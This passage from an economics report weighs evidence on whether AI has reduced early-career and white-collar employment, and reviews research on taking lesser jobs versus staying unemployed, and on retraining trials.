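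Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used government hiring records, which cover far more firms than ADP's data but sort workers by industry instead of occupation. Tucker found that early-career employment fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release in the fifth of industry-and-state groups most exposed to AI, mainly because firms hired fewer people. Employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured as a share of a workforce that had shrunk.

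### What else could have caused it

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI. They employ more graduates, more of their work can be done at home, and they boomed during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much of the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 remains after allowing for some of these differences:

| Allowing for | Most exposed fifth compared with least exposed |
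|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% |
| Remote work | −15% |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9% |
| All three | −8% |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. How to interpret the fall from 18 to 9 percent depends on why the share of graduates matters. If AI is good at what colleges teach, a high share of graduates is part of how AI causes harm, and adjusting for it hides the effect. If the market for graduates weakened for other reasons, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is better. The data cannot show which explanation is right, so the range of plausible estimates is wide.

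The main argument against AI as the cause of worsening job prospects in AI-exposed occupations is timing. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) combined monthly unemployment insurance claims with employment figures to estimate each occupation's risk of unemployment. The risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and vanished in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. The risk then levelled off, although AI was spreading.

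The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022. Frank and colleagues let the effect of AI exposure vary with the interest rate, and found that the rate accounted for most of the narrowing. A separate effect for the period after ChatGPT looked large when they left interest rates out of the model, but explained almost nothing more once they included them. Anyone who dates the start of AI's effect to November 2022 and ignores interest rates will therefore attribute to AI a change that higher borrowing costs may have caused.

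Frank and colleagues also studied new graduates, using more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and later entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and those gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release. But graduates whose courses had covered more of the work that AI can do found jobs faster after the release, and earned more in their first job if they entered a highly exposed occupation. The salaries are estimates by the company that supplied the profiles, and the sample leaves out anyone who had not found a job within three years.

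In the payroll study, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. By late 2022, they had lost the first 13 points, which only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took them below their 2018–2019 relative position, and the decline continued after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. People who were never hired generally cannot claim unemployment benefits, so a collapse in hiring could leave the claims data almost unchanged. Frank and colleagues' claims data also end in October 2025 and their job histories in December 2024, while the payroll gap was still widening in June 2026. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain much of the early deterioration, but they explain the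 later part poorly. Tucker estimates that monetary policy accounts for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment through mid-2025, and finds no evidence that it explains the rapid drop in hiring.

Remote work may also explain the decline in junior hiring. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the Harvard economist David Deming dates the decline to about six months before ChatGPT and thinks remote work is the likelier cause. New staff learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, so firms whose teams work from home have a reason to prefer people who need no training. A New York Fed analysis that OPB describes found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young workers' unemployment. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the gap in jobs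 that cannot be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work and AI may also act together, since some research suggests that firms that took up remote work were quicker to adopt AI.

### Unemployment among new graduates

If AI were raising unemployment among recent graduates, the effect should have been visible in summer 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) argues that this may have been the first summer in which firms used AI widely enough for researchers to detect an effect. Fairlie and Wu used the main US household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had left education and whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared each summer with earlier summers.

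Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among young graduates did not rise significantly in summer 2026 compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They also counted graduates who want a job but are not searching, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them adds nearly two percentage points to the rate in a typical period, but this wider rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Across occupations, they found some sign that unemployment was higher where remote work was more common.

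The Economic Policy Institute argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the rise in unemployment among young graduates over the past three years, because unemployment has also risen over the same three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. It adds that 85 percent of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years.

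These arguments are good evidence against mass joblessness among graduates, but weaker evidence against harm. Graduates who cannot get office work may take jobs that would have gone to people without degrees, as Daron Acemoglu suggested about displaced workers generally. Unemployment would then rise in both groups, and comparing them would not show an effect even if AI had caused the rise. Fairlie and Wu's comparison with older graduates avoids this problem, but neither comparison measures whether graduates' jobs have become worse. The New York Fed's underemployment rate, which is meant to measure that, was no higher in the third quarter of 2026 than at the end of 2025.

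### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported the study in November 2026. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

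The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers, which fits the payroll evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. The share hardly changed in the wider economy. The researchers say higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring may also have contributed.

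The fall of 700,000 is a direct count, but the shortfall of 1.5 million is the gap between a count and an extrapolated trend, so it depends on the years used to set the trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* starts in 2015 instead of 2005, uses a somewhat different group of industries, and gets a shortfall of about 3 million. In a workforce of about 32 million, each extra half a percentage point of assumed annual growth since 2019 adds about 1.1 million missing jobs. Nobody can observe how fast employment should have grown, so these figures are best read as evidence that white-collar hiring has been weak for years, though the size of the shortfall is uncertain and its cause is unproven.

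Most of the people who would have held the 1.5 million missing jobs are presumably not unemployed. If all of them were, they would make up more than a fifth of the 6.9 million Americans who were unemployed in November 2026, when the unemployment rate (U-3) was only 4.0 percent. They may instead be among the 4.4 million extra workers in other industries, still in education, or outside the labour force. The study's headline number does not show how many are in each group.

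### Where graduates went

The best direct evidence of worse jobs comes from *Graduating Into Disruption*, a US Census Bureau working paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026). They measured each college major's exposure to AI by averaging the exposure scores of the occupations its graduates typically entered before AI spread. A computer science graduate who ends up managing a shop therefore still counts as exposed, whereas studies that sort people by their current job would count her as barely exposed.

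*Graduating into Disruption* uses records of graduates' employment and earnings to track each major before and after the arrival of ChatGPT. It reports that, for the graduates most exposed to AI, employment shortly after college fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Lower employment alone could not explain a 13 percent loss in earnings. Suppose that 80 percent of these graduates would otherwise have had jobs, and that the earnings figure counts people without work as earning nothing. A fall in employment to 75 percent would then cut average earnings by about 6 percent, and those in work would have to earn about 7 percent less to account for the rest. If the earnings figure leaves out people without jobs, the whole loss is among those who have jobs. Either way, a good part of the loss comes from worse jobs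 rather than from having no job. The figures cover the start of these graduates' careers, and some may catch up.

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington research group, asked whether young graduates with degrees exposed to AI are now more likely to work outside their field, as when a software developer becomes a retail manager. EIG's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* reports no sign of this. It suggests several possible reasons, including that what degrees teach and what jobs involve may be changing, while those occupations still have room for new graduates.

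The two findings can both be true because a sector is an industry, such as finance or retail, while an occupation is the work itself. A programmer who takes a job with a county government instead of a software company has moved to a lower-paying sector but stayed in the same occupation. She earns less but still uses her skills, so she is not underemployed. On this evidence, graduates' first jobs have got worse, but it is not yet clear how many of those jobs don't use the graduates' skills.

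### Where workers leaving declining occupations went

There is less evidence about people already in work. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, by Song, Brand and colleagues, studies Americans who changed occupation between 2018 and 2024. It uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment projections to sort occupations into growing, stable and declining, and keeps only those with an AI exposure score above 0.5. Among these highly exposed occupations, telemarketers, data entry keyers and typists, for example, are declining, while software developers and data scientists are growing. The researchers identified each person's move from a supplement to the main household survey, which asks people about their current job and their longest job in the previous year.

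Among people who left a declining occupation, 38 percent went to another declining one and about 28 percent to a growing one, a ratio of 1.4. Among those who left a stable occupation, about 23 percent went to a declining one and 29 percent to a growing one, a ratio of 0.8. The first ratio is 1.7 times the second. These figures do not match the study's best-known result, that people who leave a declining occupation are 5.2 times likelier to enter another declining occupation than a growing one.

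The figure of 5.2 comes from the same kind of comparison, made in a model that also adjusts for workers' characteristics and for the size of the occupations they could move into. It is the ratio of two odds ratios:

2.44 ÷ 0.47 = 5.2

The relative odds of entering a declining occupation instead of a stable one were 2.44 times as high for people leaving declining occupations as for people leaving stable ones. For entering a growing occupation instead of a stable one, they were 0.47 times as high. Still, more than a quarter of the people leaving declining occupations reached a growing one.

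Song and colleagues also report that nearly 70 percent of moves from one declining occupation to another were sideways or down. They count a move as upward if the new occupation's median earnings are at least 5 percent higher, so someone who doubles her own pay can still count as having moved sideways. For white workers aged 35 to 56 with a high-school diploma, the chance of moving up was about 41 percent when leaving a declining occupation for any other, compared with 34 percent when leaving a stable occupation and 31 percent when leaving a growing one. One likely reason is that many declining clerical occupations pay little, so more of the alternatives pay better.

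None of this shows that AI caused the moves. The study classifies occupations as declining using Bureau of Labor Statistics projections, which reflect everything the Bureau expects to matter, including trade and an ageing population. Most of the study period came before ChatGPT, and many people in the sample changed occupation by choice. Because the study leaves out less exposed occupations, one cannot tell whether a clerk in a declining occupation is more stuck than a machine operator in one. It also covers only people who had a job in both years, so it misses anyone who gave up looking for work. Rates of leaving hardly differed, at 10.1 percent a year in declining and stable occupations and 9.5 percent in growing ones. The study does describe well the position that a displaced office worker would start from, since many of the most likely next jobs are shrinking too.

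### Pay, hours and freelance work

Economists disagree about whether AI has reduced pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, an Apollo study by Edlich and Slok (2026), compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Claude to decide which were exposed to AI. Real wage growth in exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. The study estimates that 5.8 million workers lose a combined $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. Service workers and the lowest-paid quarter lost the most, while top earners had no significant loss.

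By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment adjusted while pay barely changed. Young people's starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. Among workers who stayed with the same firm, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. The data cover only base salary, so they would miss cuts to bonuses, commission or overtime, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

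The Dallas Fed's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (2026) reports that in fields exposed to AI, such as computer systems design, jobs are disappearing while wages rise, mostly for experienced workers. This fits the idea that AI replaces what beginners know and makes experienced workers more productive. But average pay in a field also rises when firms stop hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise.

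The Apollo figures look too large to come from AI alone. Edlich and Slok put the fall for service workers at 24.3 percent, a lot for a technology that had been in use for about two years. Low-paid Americans had received unusually large pay rises during the labour shortages after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown since 2023 may be a return to normal. As in the studies that use November 2022 as their starting point, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other changes at about the same time.

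Labour data so far show little sign that AI has shortened people's hours. Several studies that Frank and colleagues review found little effect on wages or hours. The number of Americans who can find only part-time work did not grow during 2026. But most of the payroll evidence concerns full-time staff.

Freelancers are mostly missing from these data because they are not on a payroll and most cannot claim ordinary unemployment insurance. When a publisher stops sending work to a freelance translator, no firm reports a layoff and the translator may still count as employed. Interpreters and translators have an exposure score of 82 percent, among the highest of any occupation, and many work for themselves. Their losses would appear first as fewer hours and lower income, the kind of underemployment that payroll and claims records measure worst.

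### Older workers

In past technological change, people who lost jobs late in their careers often left work for good. If the same were happening to office workers, departures from exposed occupations would rise, since they include both retirements and layoffs. Payroll records instead show departures falling at every age. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people over 50 grew about 1 percent less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

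There are also hints that older staff are being pushed out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by how much people used Claude in early 2025, employment of the over-50s was about 4 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in use. With usage data from later months, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether there was a difference. They also cite research in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk for computer workers rose after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California and Washington. If older staff are being pushed out, it is happening in particular places and occupations and does not yet show in the national figures.

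If an older worker does lose her job, data from a sample of firms show that she has left, but not whether she found work elsewhere, retired, or is still applying for jobs. Follow-up studies of people displaced by AI will need several more years of records.

### Evidence from Denmark

Researchers in Denmark can link workers' survey answers about AI use to government records. In the second round of this research, as Frank and colleagues describe it, nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported them, but there was no measurable effect on earnings. AI users earned more than non-users, but they already did before ChatGPT. Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily, so job protection probably doesn't explain the lack of a measurable effect.

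The earlier Danish results show no effect of AI on employment, but they do not rule out a small one. According to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), they are compatible with a fall in employment of up to a third of a percentage point. A fall of that size would equal about 35 percent of the working time that AI had saved, which was less than 1 percent of all working time. Firms could therefore be turning a third of every hour saved into lost jobs without the Danish data showing it, because AI had saved so few hours. If AI saved 10 percent of working time and firms behaved the same way, employment would fall by about 3.5 percent.

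The same paper finds that American employment grew very slightly more slowly in more exposed occupations between May 2022 and May 2025, though the difference was indistinguishable from zero, and that this result, too, does not rule out sizeable displacement. The small effects found in these years are therefore a weak guide to what happens once AI does more of the work. Frank and colleagues note that the length of task AI models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and most of the studies here use data that end before mid-2026.

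### Who could move if they had to

Since AI exposure does not show who will lose a job, some researchers have asked who would cope worst with losing one. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations that employ about 96 percent of American workers. It has four parts:

- savings, measured as the median worker's wealth apart from home, business and vehicles, minus unsecured debts
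- transferable skills, measured as how closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations
- local jobs, measured as how densely employed the areas are where people in the occupation live
- age, measured as the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

The skills part is an average over all the occupations a worker could move to:

*T* = sum of *E* × *s* × (1 + *g*) ÷ sum of *E* × (1 + *g*)

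*E* is the number of jobs in the other occupation, *s* is its similarity to the worker's own, and *g* is its projected growth over ten years. Suppose there are only two other occupations, each with a million jobs. One has a similarity of 0.9 and is projected to shrink by 10 percent, and the other has a similarity of 0.5 and is projected to grow by 10 percent. Then *T* is (0.81 + 0.55) ÷ (0.9 + 1.1), or 0.68.

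Manning and Aguirre measure each of the four parts in standard deviations above or below the average, take the mean of the four, and rank occupations by it. An occupation that scores 30 is better placed than the occupations of 30 percent of American workers.

The result is more reassuring than exposure figures alone, because 26.5 million of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Financial analysts and web developers, for example, are highly exposed, but they tend to have savings, live near many employers and have skills that other jobs use. The remaining concern is the 6.1 million people, 4.2 percent of the workforce, whose occupations are in both the most exposed quarter and the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

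| Occupation | Exposure score | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 54% | 30 | 229,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
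| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |

The first three occupations account for more than four fifths of the 6.1 million. Claims clerks are just above the cut-off of 25, so the claims handler is not counted in that total, though her prospects are probably similar to those of workers who are. The places with the highest shares are college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. Even there the share is at most about 7 percent, so no city faces a collapse like that of a steel town.

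The index by Manning and Aguirre scores occupations, not individual people, so a 30-year-old secretary with savings gets the same score as a 60-year-old secretary with debts. Manning and Aguirre say it does not forecast who will lose a job. They weight its four parts equally for simplicity, but accept that some may matter more than others.

A more serious weakness is that the skills part takes little account of AI. In the example above, the shrinking occupation still counts for almost as much as the growing one. A payroll clerk's skills count as transferable because they suit bookkeeping, though AI may be reducing demand for both jobs, as Fan's model of similar occupations would predict. Manning and Aguirre raise a related problem. If many displaced clerks moved into child care, the influx could change how vulnerable workers in both occupations are, even though child care has little AI exposure.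 The 26.5 million workers who look well placed today may have fewer options if AI simultaneously affects the other occupations they could move into.

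## Whether a lesser job is better than no job

The models of job search compare a lesser job with a longer search mainly by income. Huckfeldt's also assumes that people in lesser jobs look for better ones as effectively as the unemployed do, which may be wrong. If a year at the hotel makes other insurers less willing to interview the claims handler, taking the job hurts her prospects in a way that her pay does not reflect. A year without work might hurt her prospects more, and might harm her health as well.

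### Sending employers fictitious applications

People who end up in lesser jobs may differ from other applicants in ways that employers notice but researchers do not. Some researchers avoid this problem by sending made-up applications to real vacancies. They make the applications otherwise alike in everything that matters and randomly choose which ones show a year of unemployment or lesser work. Then they count callbacks, which are invitations to an interview or to discuss the job. Apart from chance, any difference in callbacks comes from how employers react to the work history.

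The sociologist Pedulla (2016), in *Penalized or Protected?*, sent 2,420 applications to 1,210 openings in five American cities in 2012 and 2013. The jobs were in sales, bookkeeping, management and office administration. Every applicant had a degree and about six years of relevant experience, followed by twelve months that varied:

| Last twelve months | Callbacks, men | Callbacks, women |
|---|---|---|
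| Full-time job at own skill level | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Part-time job | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| Temporary agency work | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Job below own skill level | 4.7% | 5.2% |
| No job | 4.2% | 7.5% |

Men who had stayed in full-time work that matched their skills needed about 10 applications to get one callback. Men who had spent a year in a job below their skill level needed about 21, and those who had been out of work for a year needed about 24. Women in jobs below their skill level also got half as many callbacks as women in full-time work that matched their skills, but working part-time did not reduce women's callbacks. Pedulla suggests that employers expect women to work part-time for family reasons but suspect that a man who works part-time could not get a full-time job.

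The experiment is too small to show whether a lesser job is better or worse than none. With an overall callback rate of 7.4 percent, it produced only about 180 callbacks across ten groups. That is enough to show that a job below one's skill level hurts an applicant's chances of a callback, but not to distinguish a rate of 4.7 percent from one of 4.2 percent.

To find out what employers were thinking, Pedulla also asked 903 people who make hiring decisions to rate similar résumés for an accounting clerk's job. Doubts about skills and experience explained 63 percent of the penalty for men who had worked below their skill level. For men who had worked part-time, doubts about commitment explained 40 percent. A skills test might reassure an employer who thinks a year at a hotel desk has weakened someone's bookkeeping, but it would not help a man whose commitment the employer doubts.

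### Where the experiments disagree

Some American researchers found that employers preferred unemployed applicants to those who had taken a lesser job. For *Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed*, Farber, Silverman and von Wachter applied for administrative support jobs as fictional women with degrees and experience. Applicants who had taken a lesser interim job got fewer callbacks than those who were unemployed, and the length of unemployment made no difference. A later experiment by Farber, Herbst and colleagues, *Whom Do Employers Want?* (2019), found that applicants who had been out of work for 52 weeks got fewer callbacks, but length still made no difference among spells of 24 weeks or less.

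For *Unemployment, Underemployment, and Employment Opportunities* (2015), Nunley, Pugh and colleagues sent 9,396 résumés in 2013 to employers in seven American cities, for jobs in fields such as banking, insurance and marketing. All the applicants had finished a bachelor's degree in May 2010. Half had since worked in the field they were applying to, and half as shop assistants for a national retailer. The shop assistants got about 25 percent fewer callbacks. Among applicants who still had their jobs, the gap was about 30 percent. Being unemployed for three, six or twelve months made no detectable difference to callbacks.

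Nunley and colleagues also found that unemployed applicants who had left shop jobs got more callbacks than applicants who still worked in shops. A three-month internship in the relevant industry, done four years earlier, raised callbacks for applicants working in shops by about 17 percent. This suggests that employers use a lesser job to guess at qualities they cannot see, and judge applicants less harshly when they have other evidence.

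In Belgium, however, employers preferred applicants who had taken a lesser job to those who had been unemployed. Baert and Verhaest (2014), in *Unemployment or Overeducation*, compared how 540 employers each replied to applications from three invented young men. One had just graduated. The other two had graduated a year earlier, and one had been unemployed since, while the other had worked in a job two levels below his education, such as a clerical post for someone with a master's degree. The new graduate got a positive reply from 27 percent of employers, the overqualified man from 25 percent and the unemployed man from 22 percent. Thirty-nine employers replied positively to the overqualified man but not the unemployed man, and 23 did the reverse. For permanent jobs alone, the difference between these two men was too small to rule out chance.

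Differences in study design may explain much of the conflict. All the applicants in the Belgian experiment were out of work when they applied, so those who had taken a lesser job could start as soon as those who had stayed unemployed. The American shop assistants who were still in their jobs would have had to give notice. The overqualified Belgians had spent one year in a lesser job, while some of the Americans had spent nearly three. The Belgians were also applying for entry-level jobs, where any work is a sign of reliability. Pedulla's applicants were offering six years of relevant experience, and a year of unrelated work raised doubts about whether that experience was still current.

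Experience seems to help beginners in Sweden too, though weakly. For *Gig-Jobs*, Hensvik and Adermon (2020) sent about 10,000 applications for low-skilled jobs from young men who had left school a year earlier. Among applicants with Swedish-sounding names, those working for a gig platform got about 2 percentage points more callbacks than the unemployed, and those in a similar ordinary job got about 4 points more. Only the gain from the ordinary job was statistically significant. Applicants with Arabic-sounding names got roughly half as many callbacks, and no kind of work experience improved their chances.

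### How long unemployment takes to do damage

The effect of unemployment on callbacks depends on how long it lasts. D'hert, Baert and Lippens (2024), in *Unemployment, Inactivity, and Hiring Chances*, combined experiments covering nearly 67,000 fictitious applications in seven countries. For each one they calculated:

callback ratio = callback rate of unemployed applicants ÷ callback rate of employed applicants

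Applicants who had been unemployed for up to six months got about 8 percent more callbacks than employed ones, though the confidence interval included zero. Adjusting for differences between the studies and removing outliers raised the advantage to 17 percent. Applicants unemployed for 13 to 18 months got 21 percent fewer callbacks than employed ones, and those unemployed for 19 to 36 months got 27 percent fewer. Employers probably value someone who can start at once, but after a long spell of unemployment they wonder why nobody else has hired the applicant.

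Many of the studies that found no effect of unemployment, including Nunley's, did not test spells longer than a year. Past unemployment seems to matter little once a person has found a job. D'hert and colleagues report that none of the field experiments found a penalty in that case.

Ghent University's *Unemployment, inactivity, and hiring chances* (2026), a summary of the published version, adds that the penalty is larger when jobs are plentiful, because employers are then more likely to blame the applicant. The evidence is weaker than the summary implies, since the pattern disappeared in the earlier version when the researchers removed outliers. If the pattern holds, a clerk who is out of work while American unemployment is about 4 percent may face more suspicion than one who lost her job in a recession. Employers might blame applicants less if they know that AI has removed thousands of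 similar jobs, but none of the experiments covered here tested that.

Callback rates don't account for how many applications a person can send. Suppose the claims handler sends 20 a month while unemployed and 10 a month while working full time at the hotel. At the callback rates for women in Pedulla's experiment, she would get 1.5 callbacks a month while unemployed and 0.5 while working at the hotel, mostly because the job leaves her less time to search.

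### Stepping stone or trap

Experiments with invented applicants only measure whether employers call them back. To find out whether a lesser job leads back to work that matches a person's skills, researchers have to follow real people. Because those people choose which jobs to take, differences in their later work may not be caused by the lesser job.

Suppose that 100 people lose their jobs. Fifty are strong candidates with a 60 percent chance of finding matched work within a year, and fifty are weak candidates with a 20 percent chance. Suppose also that taking an interim job does not change these chances. If 40 strong candidates and 10 weak ones take interim jobs, 26 of those 50 people will find matched work within a year, or 52 percent. Of the 50 who do not take interim jobs, 14 will, or 28 percent. Interim jobs would appear to nearly double people's chances, although they had no effect.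 If mostly weak candidates took them, interim jobs would appear to lower people's chances instead.

The economists David Autor and Susan Houseman found this kind of error in data on Detroit's welfare-to-work programme. People who took temporary agency jobs seemed to do better later than people who got no placement. But chance had largely determined which kind of placement people got, and Pedulla describes how the advantage vanished when Autor and Houseman used that fact to remove the effect of selection. Hensvik and Adermon add that the temporary jobs raised earnings at first, but lower earnings and less frequent work later cancelled the gain. The people in the study were low-skilled welfare recipients, so the result may not apply to an office worker with eighteen years' experience.

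A similar pattern appears among Americans who turn to gig work after losing a job. The economist Emilie Jackson compared places and people that gained access to gig platforms at different times. Hensvik and Adermon report that she found access to gig work reduced earnings losses soon after the job loss but was associated with larger losses two to four years later. People who took up gig work were also less likely to return to conventional jobs. Gig work provides income, but it takes time that people could spend looking for a better job, and they meet few colleagues who might recommend them.

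The best evidence that lesser jobs trap graduates comes from Belgium. In an earlier study of young people there, Baert, Verhaest and the economist Bart Cockx found that unemployed graduates who accepted a job below their education took longer to find one that matched it. They concluded that governments should not press graduates to take just any job early in their search. But in their experiment, Baert and Verhaest found that Belgian employers barely penalized beginners for having held such a job. If employers are not causing the delay, graduates may be getting used to the work or searching less. Baert and Verhaest therefore think short-term or part-time lesser jobs are fairly safe, because people in them are more likely to keep looking.

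Abel and Deitz found that many underemployed American graduates moved to better jobs within a few years. Canadian research cited by Nunley and colleagues found that people who graduated in recessions had lasting losses mainly because they started at worse employers, and that the less able graduates took longest to recover. Underemployment ten years after college is therefore partly a result of the first job and partly a sign of who was likely to struggle anyway. Without something like the Detroit lottery, researchers cannot tell how much each contributes.

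### Well-being and health

Being unemployed is usually harder on people at the time than having too few hours of work. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser pooled more than 300 studies in 2009 and found that about 34 percent of unemployed people had psychological problems such as depression or anxiety, compared with 16 percent of people in work. People can also lose their jobs because they are ill, which would produce a gap even if unemployment were harmless. But studies that followed the same people over time found that their mental health got worse after they lost a job and improved when they found work, so unemployment itself causes part of the harm.

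In a 2019 paper, Bell and Blanchflower compared the well-being of British workers and unemployed people, using their answers about happiness, life satisfaction, whether life feels worthwhile, anxiety and depression. Workers who wanted more hours did better on these measures than the unemployed, but worse than any other group of workers. Well-being was lower the further a worker's hours were from the hours she wanted, including among those who wanted to work less. A clerk who works 34 hours and wants 36 is therefore likely to report higher well-being than one who works 10 and wants 40.

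Overqualified people are harder to place on the same scale, because surveys usually ask them about job satisfaction, which unemployed people cannot report. Francis Green and Yu Zhu found that dissatisfaction among overqualified British graduates was concentrated among those who also said their skills went unused. A graduate in a job that does not formally require a degree may be content if the work is interesting.

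A bad enough job can be worse for mental health than no job. Peter Butterworth and colleagues followed Australians over seven years and scored their jobs on demands, control, security and fairness of pay. Mental health improved among unemployed people who moved into good jobs. It declined more among those who moved into the worst jobs than among those who stayed unemployed. Some may have taken the worst jobs because they were already desperate, but the researchers compared each person's mental health with their earlier mental health, which removes many of the differences between people.

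### The claims handler's choice

For her later prospects, the claims handler's best option looks like the 22-hour office job at her old rate. It keeps her in office work, and the employers in Pedulla's study did not penalize women for working part-time. A man would have more reason to hesitate over part-time work. The hotel job pays $56 a week more, but a year there could halve her callbacks for office jobs. If her savings and benefits last, searching full time for the first six months does little harm to her chances with employers. By the end of a year the harm is greater, and a temporary lesser job that leaves time for applications becomes easier to justify.

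This advice assumes that there are still claims jobs to return to. If AI has removed most of them, an insurer's low opinion of hotel work hardly matters, and waiting would bring her little except the strain of being unemployed. She then has to judge the hotel job by what it can lead to. A reception job could be a sensible start to a second career if receptionists there go on to become front-office managers.

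## Randomised trials of retraining

If claims work is disappearing, the claims handler could train for another occupation instead of starting again at a hotel desk. American governments have paid for such training since the 1960s. The programme set up by a 1962 federal law for workers displaced by automation mostly prepared men to be machine-shop workers, mechanics and welders, and women to do clerical work (Jacobs 2025, *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*). Many of today's displaced office workers would be leaving the kind of job that the programme prepared women for.

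### Why researchers need a lottery

Like people who take interim jobs, people who enrol in training differ from those who don't in ways that no dataset fully records, so they might have earned more even without the course.

People also tend to enrol just after a bad year, and earnings often rebound after a bad year anyway. Suppose an American bookkeeper who earns $50,000 a year loses her job and earns $20,000 the next year. She takes a course, and two years later she earns $38,000. That is $18,000 more than in her bad year, but she might have earned $38,000 without the course. Researchers can still credit the course with the whole $18,000 if they compare her with untrained people who also earned $20,000 that year. If most of those people always earn about $20,000, their earnings will not rebound as hers might have. Economists call the fall in earnings before enrolment "Ashenfelter's dip",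 after the economist Orley Ashenfelter.

A randomised trial avoids both problems because chance decides who is offered training. With enough people, the group offered training and the control group will, on average, have had equally bad years, be equally determined, and recover equally well if the training has no effect.

### Being offered training and taking it

A trial measures the effect of an offer, since researchers cannot make people attend a course or stop the control group from finding one elsewhere. To get from the offer to the training itself, they divide:

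effect of training = effect of the offer ÷ (share of the offered group who train − share of the control group who train)

Suppose a course raises a person's earnings by $2,000 a year. If everyone offered the course takes it and nobody in the control group trains, the two groups' average earnings will differ by $2,000. If 50 percent of the offered group and 41 percent of the control group train, they will differ by only $180. Dividing the $180 by 0.09, the gap in training rates, gives the $2,000 effect of the training, but it also magnifies the margin of error. If the trial measures the effect of the offer to within $500, it measures the effect of the training only to within about $5,600.

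The formula assumes that the offer changes earnings only by changing who trains, and that the control group's courses are as good as the programme's. Even then, the result applies only to people whose decision to train depended on the offer. Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000), in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, found that both dropping out and training elsewhere were common enough to matter in a trial of classroom training. They argue that training may still be useful even if a programme does no better than the courses its control group found.

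### Gains that faded

The first large national trial tested programmes under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the main US training law before WIA. It covered more than 20,000 disadvantaged adults and out-of-school young people who applied in 16 local areas between 1987 and 1989, according to Princeton University. The control group could not enrol in JTPA training for 18 months.

*Young Dropouts Benefit Little From J.T.P.A., Study Finds* (Olson, 1994) reported that adults in the programme earned more than $1,500 extra over 30 months, or roughly $50 a month. Young people had no significant gain, whichever services they received.

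Congress's audit agency, the GAO, then followed the same people through five years of social security earnings records. GAO's *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996) reports that adults offered the training did significantly better than the control group in some of the early years, but that by the fifth year neither their earnings nor their employment was significantly higher. Jacobs's summary, that the programme brought no significant improvement, is right about the fifth year but understates the adults' earlier results. The gains may have faded partly because members of the control group could enrol in JTPA courses after 18 months, and not only because the training was weak. Any who enrolled and benefited would have narrowed the gap.

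### Staff help and paid training

WIA replaced JTPA in 1998, and its trial separated two kinds of help that earlier programmes had bundled together. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, by the research firm that led the trial, reports on 28 randomly chosen local areas. Staff there enrolled more than 35,000 people between November 2011 and April 2013. A lottery put each person into one of these groups:

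- basic services only, such as a computer room for job searches
- basic services and one-to-one help from staff, but no paid training
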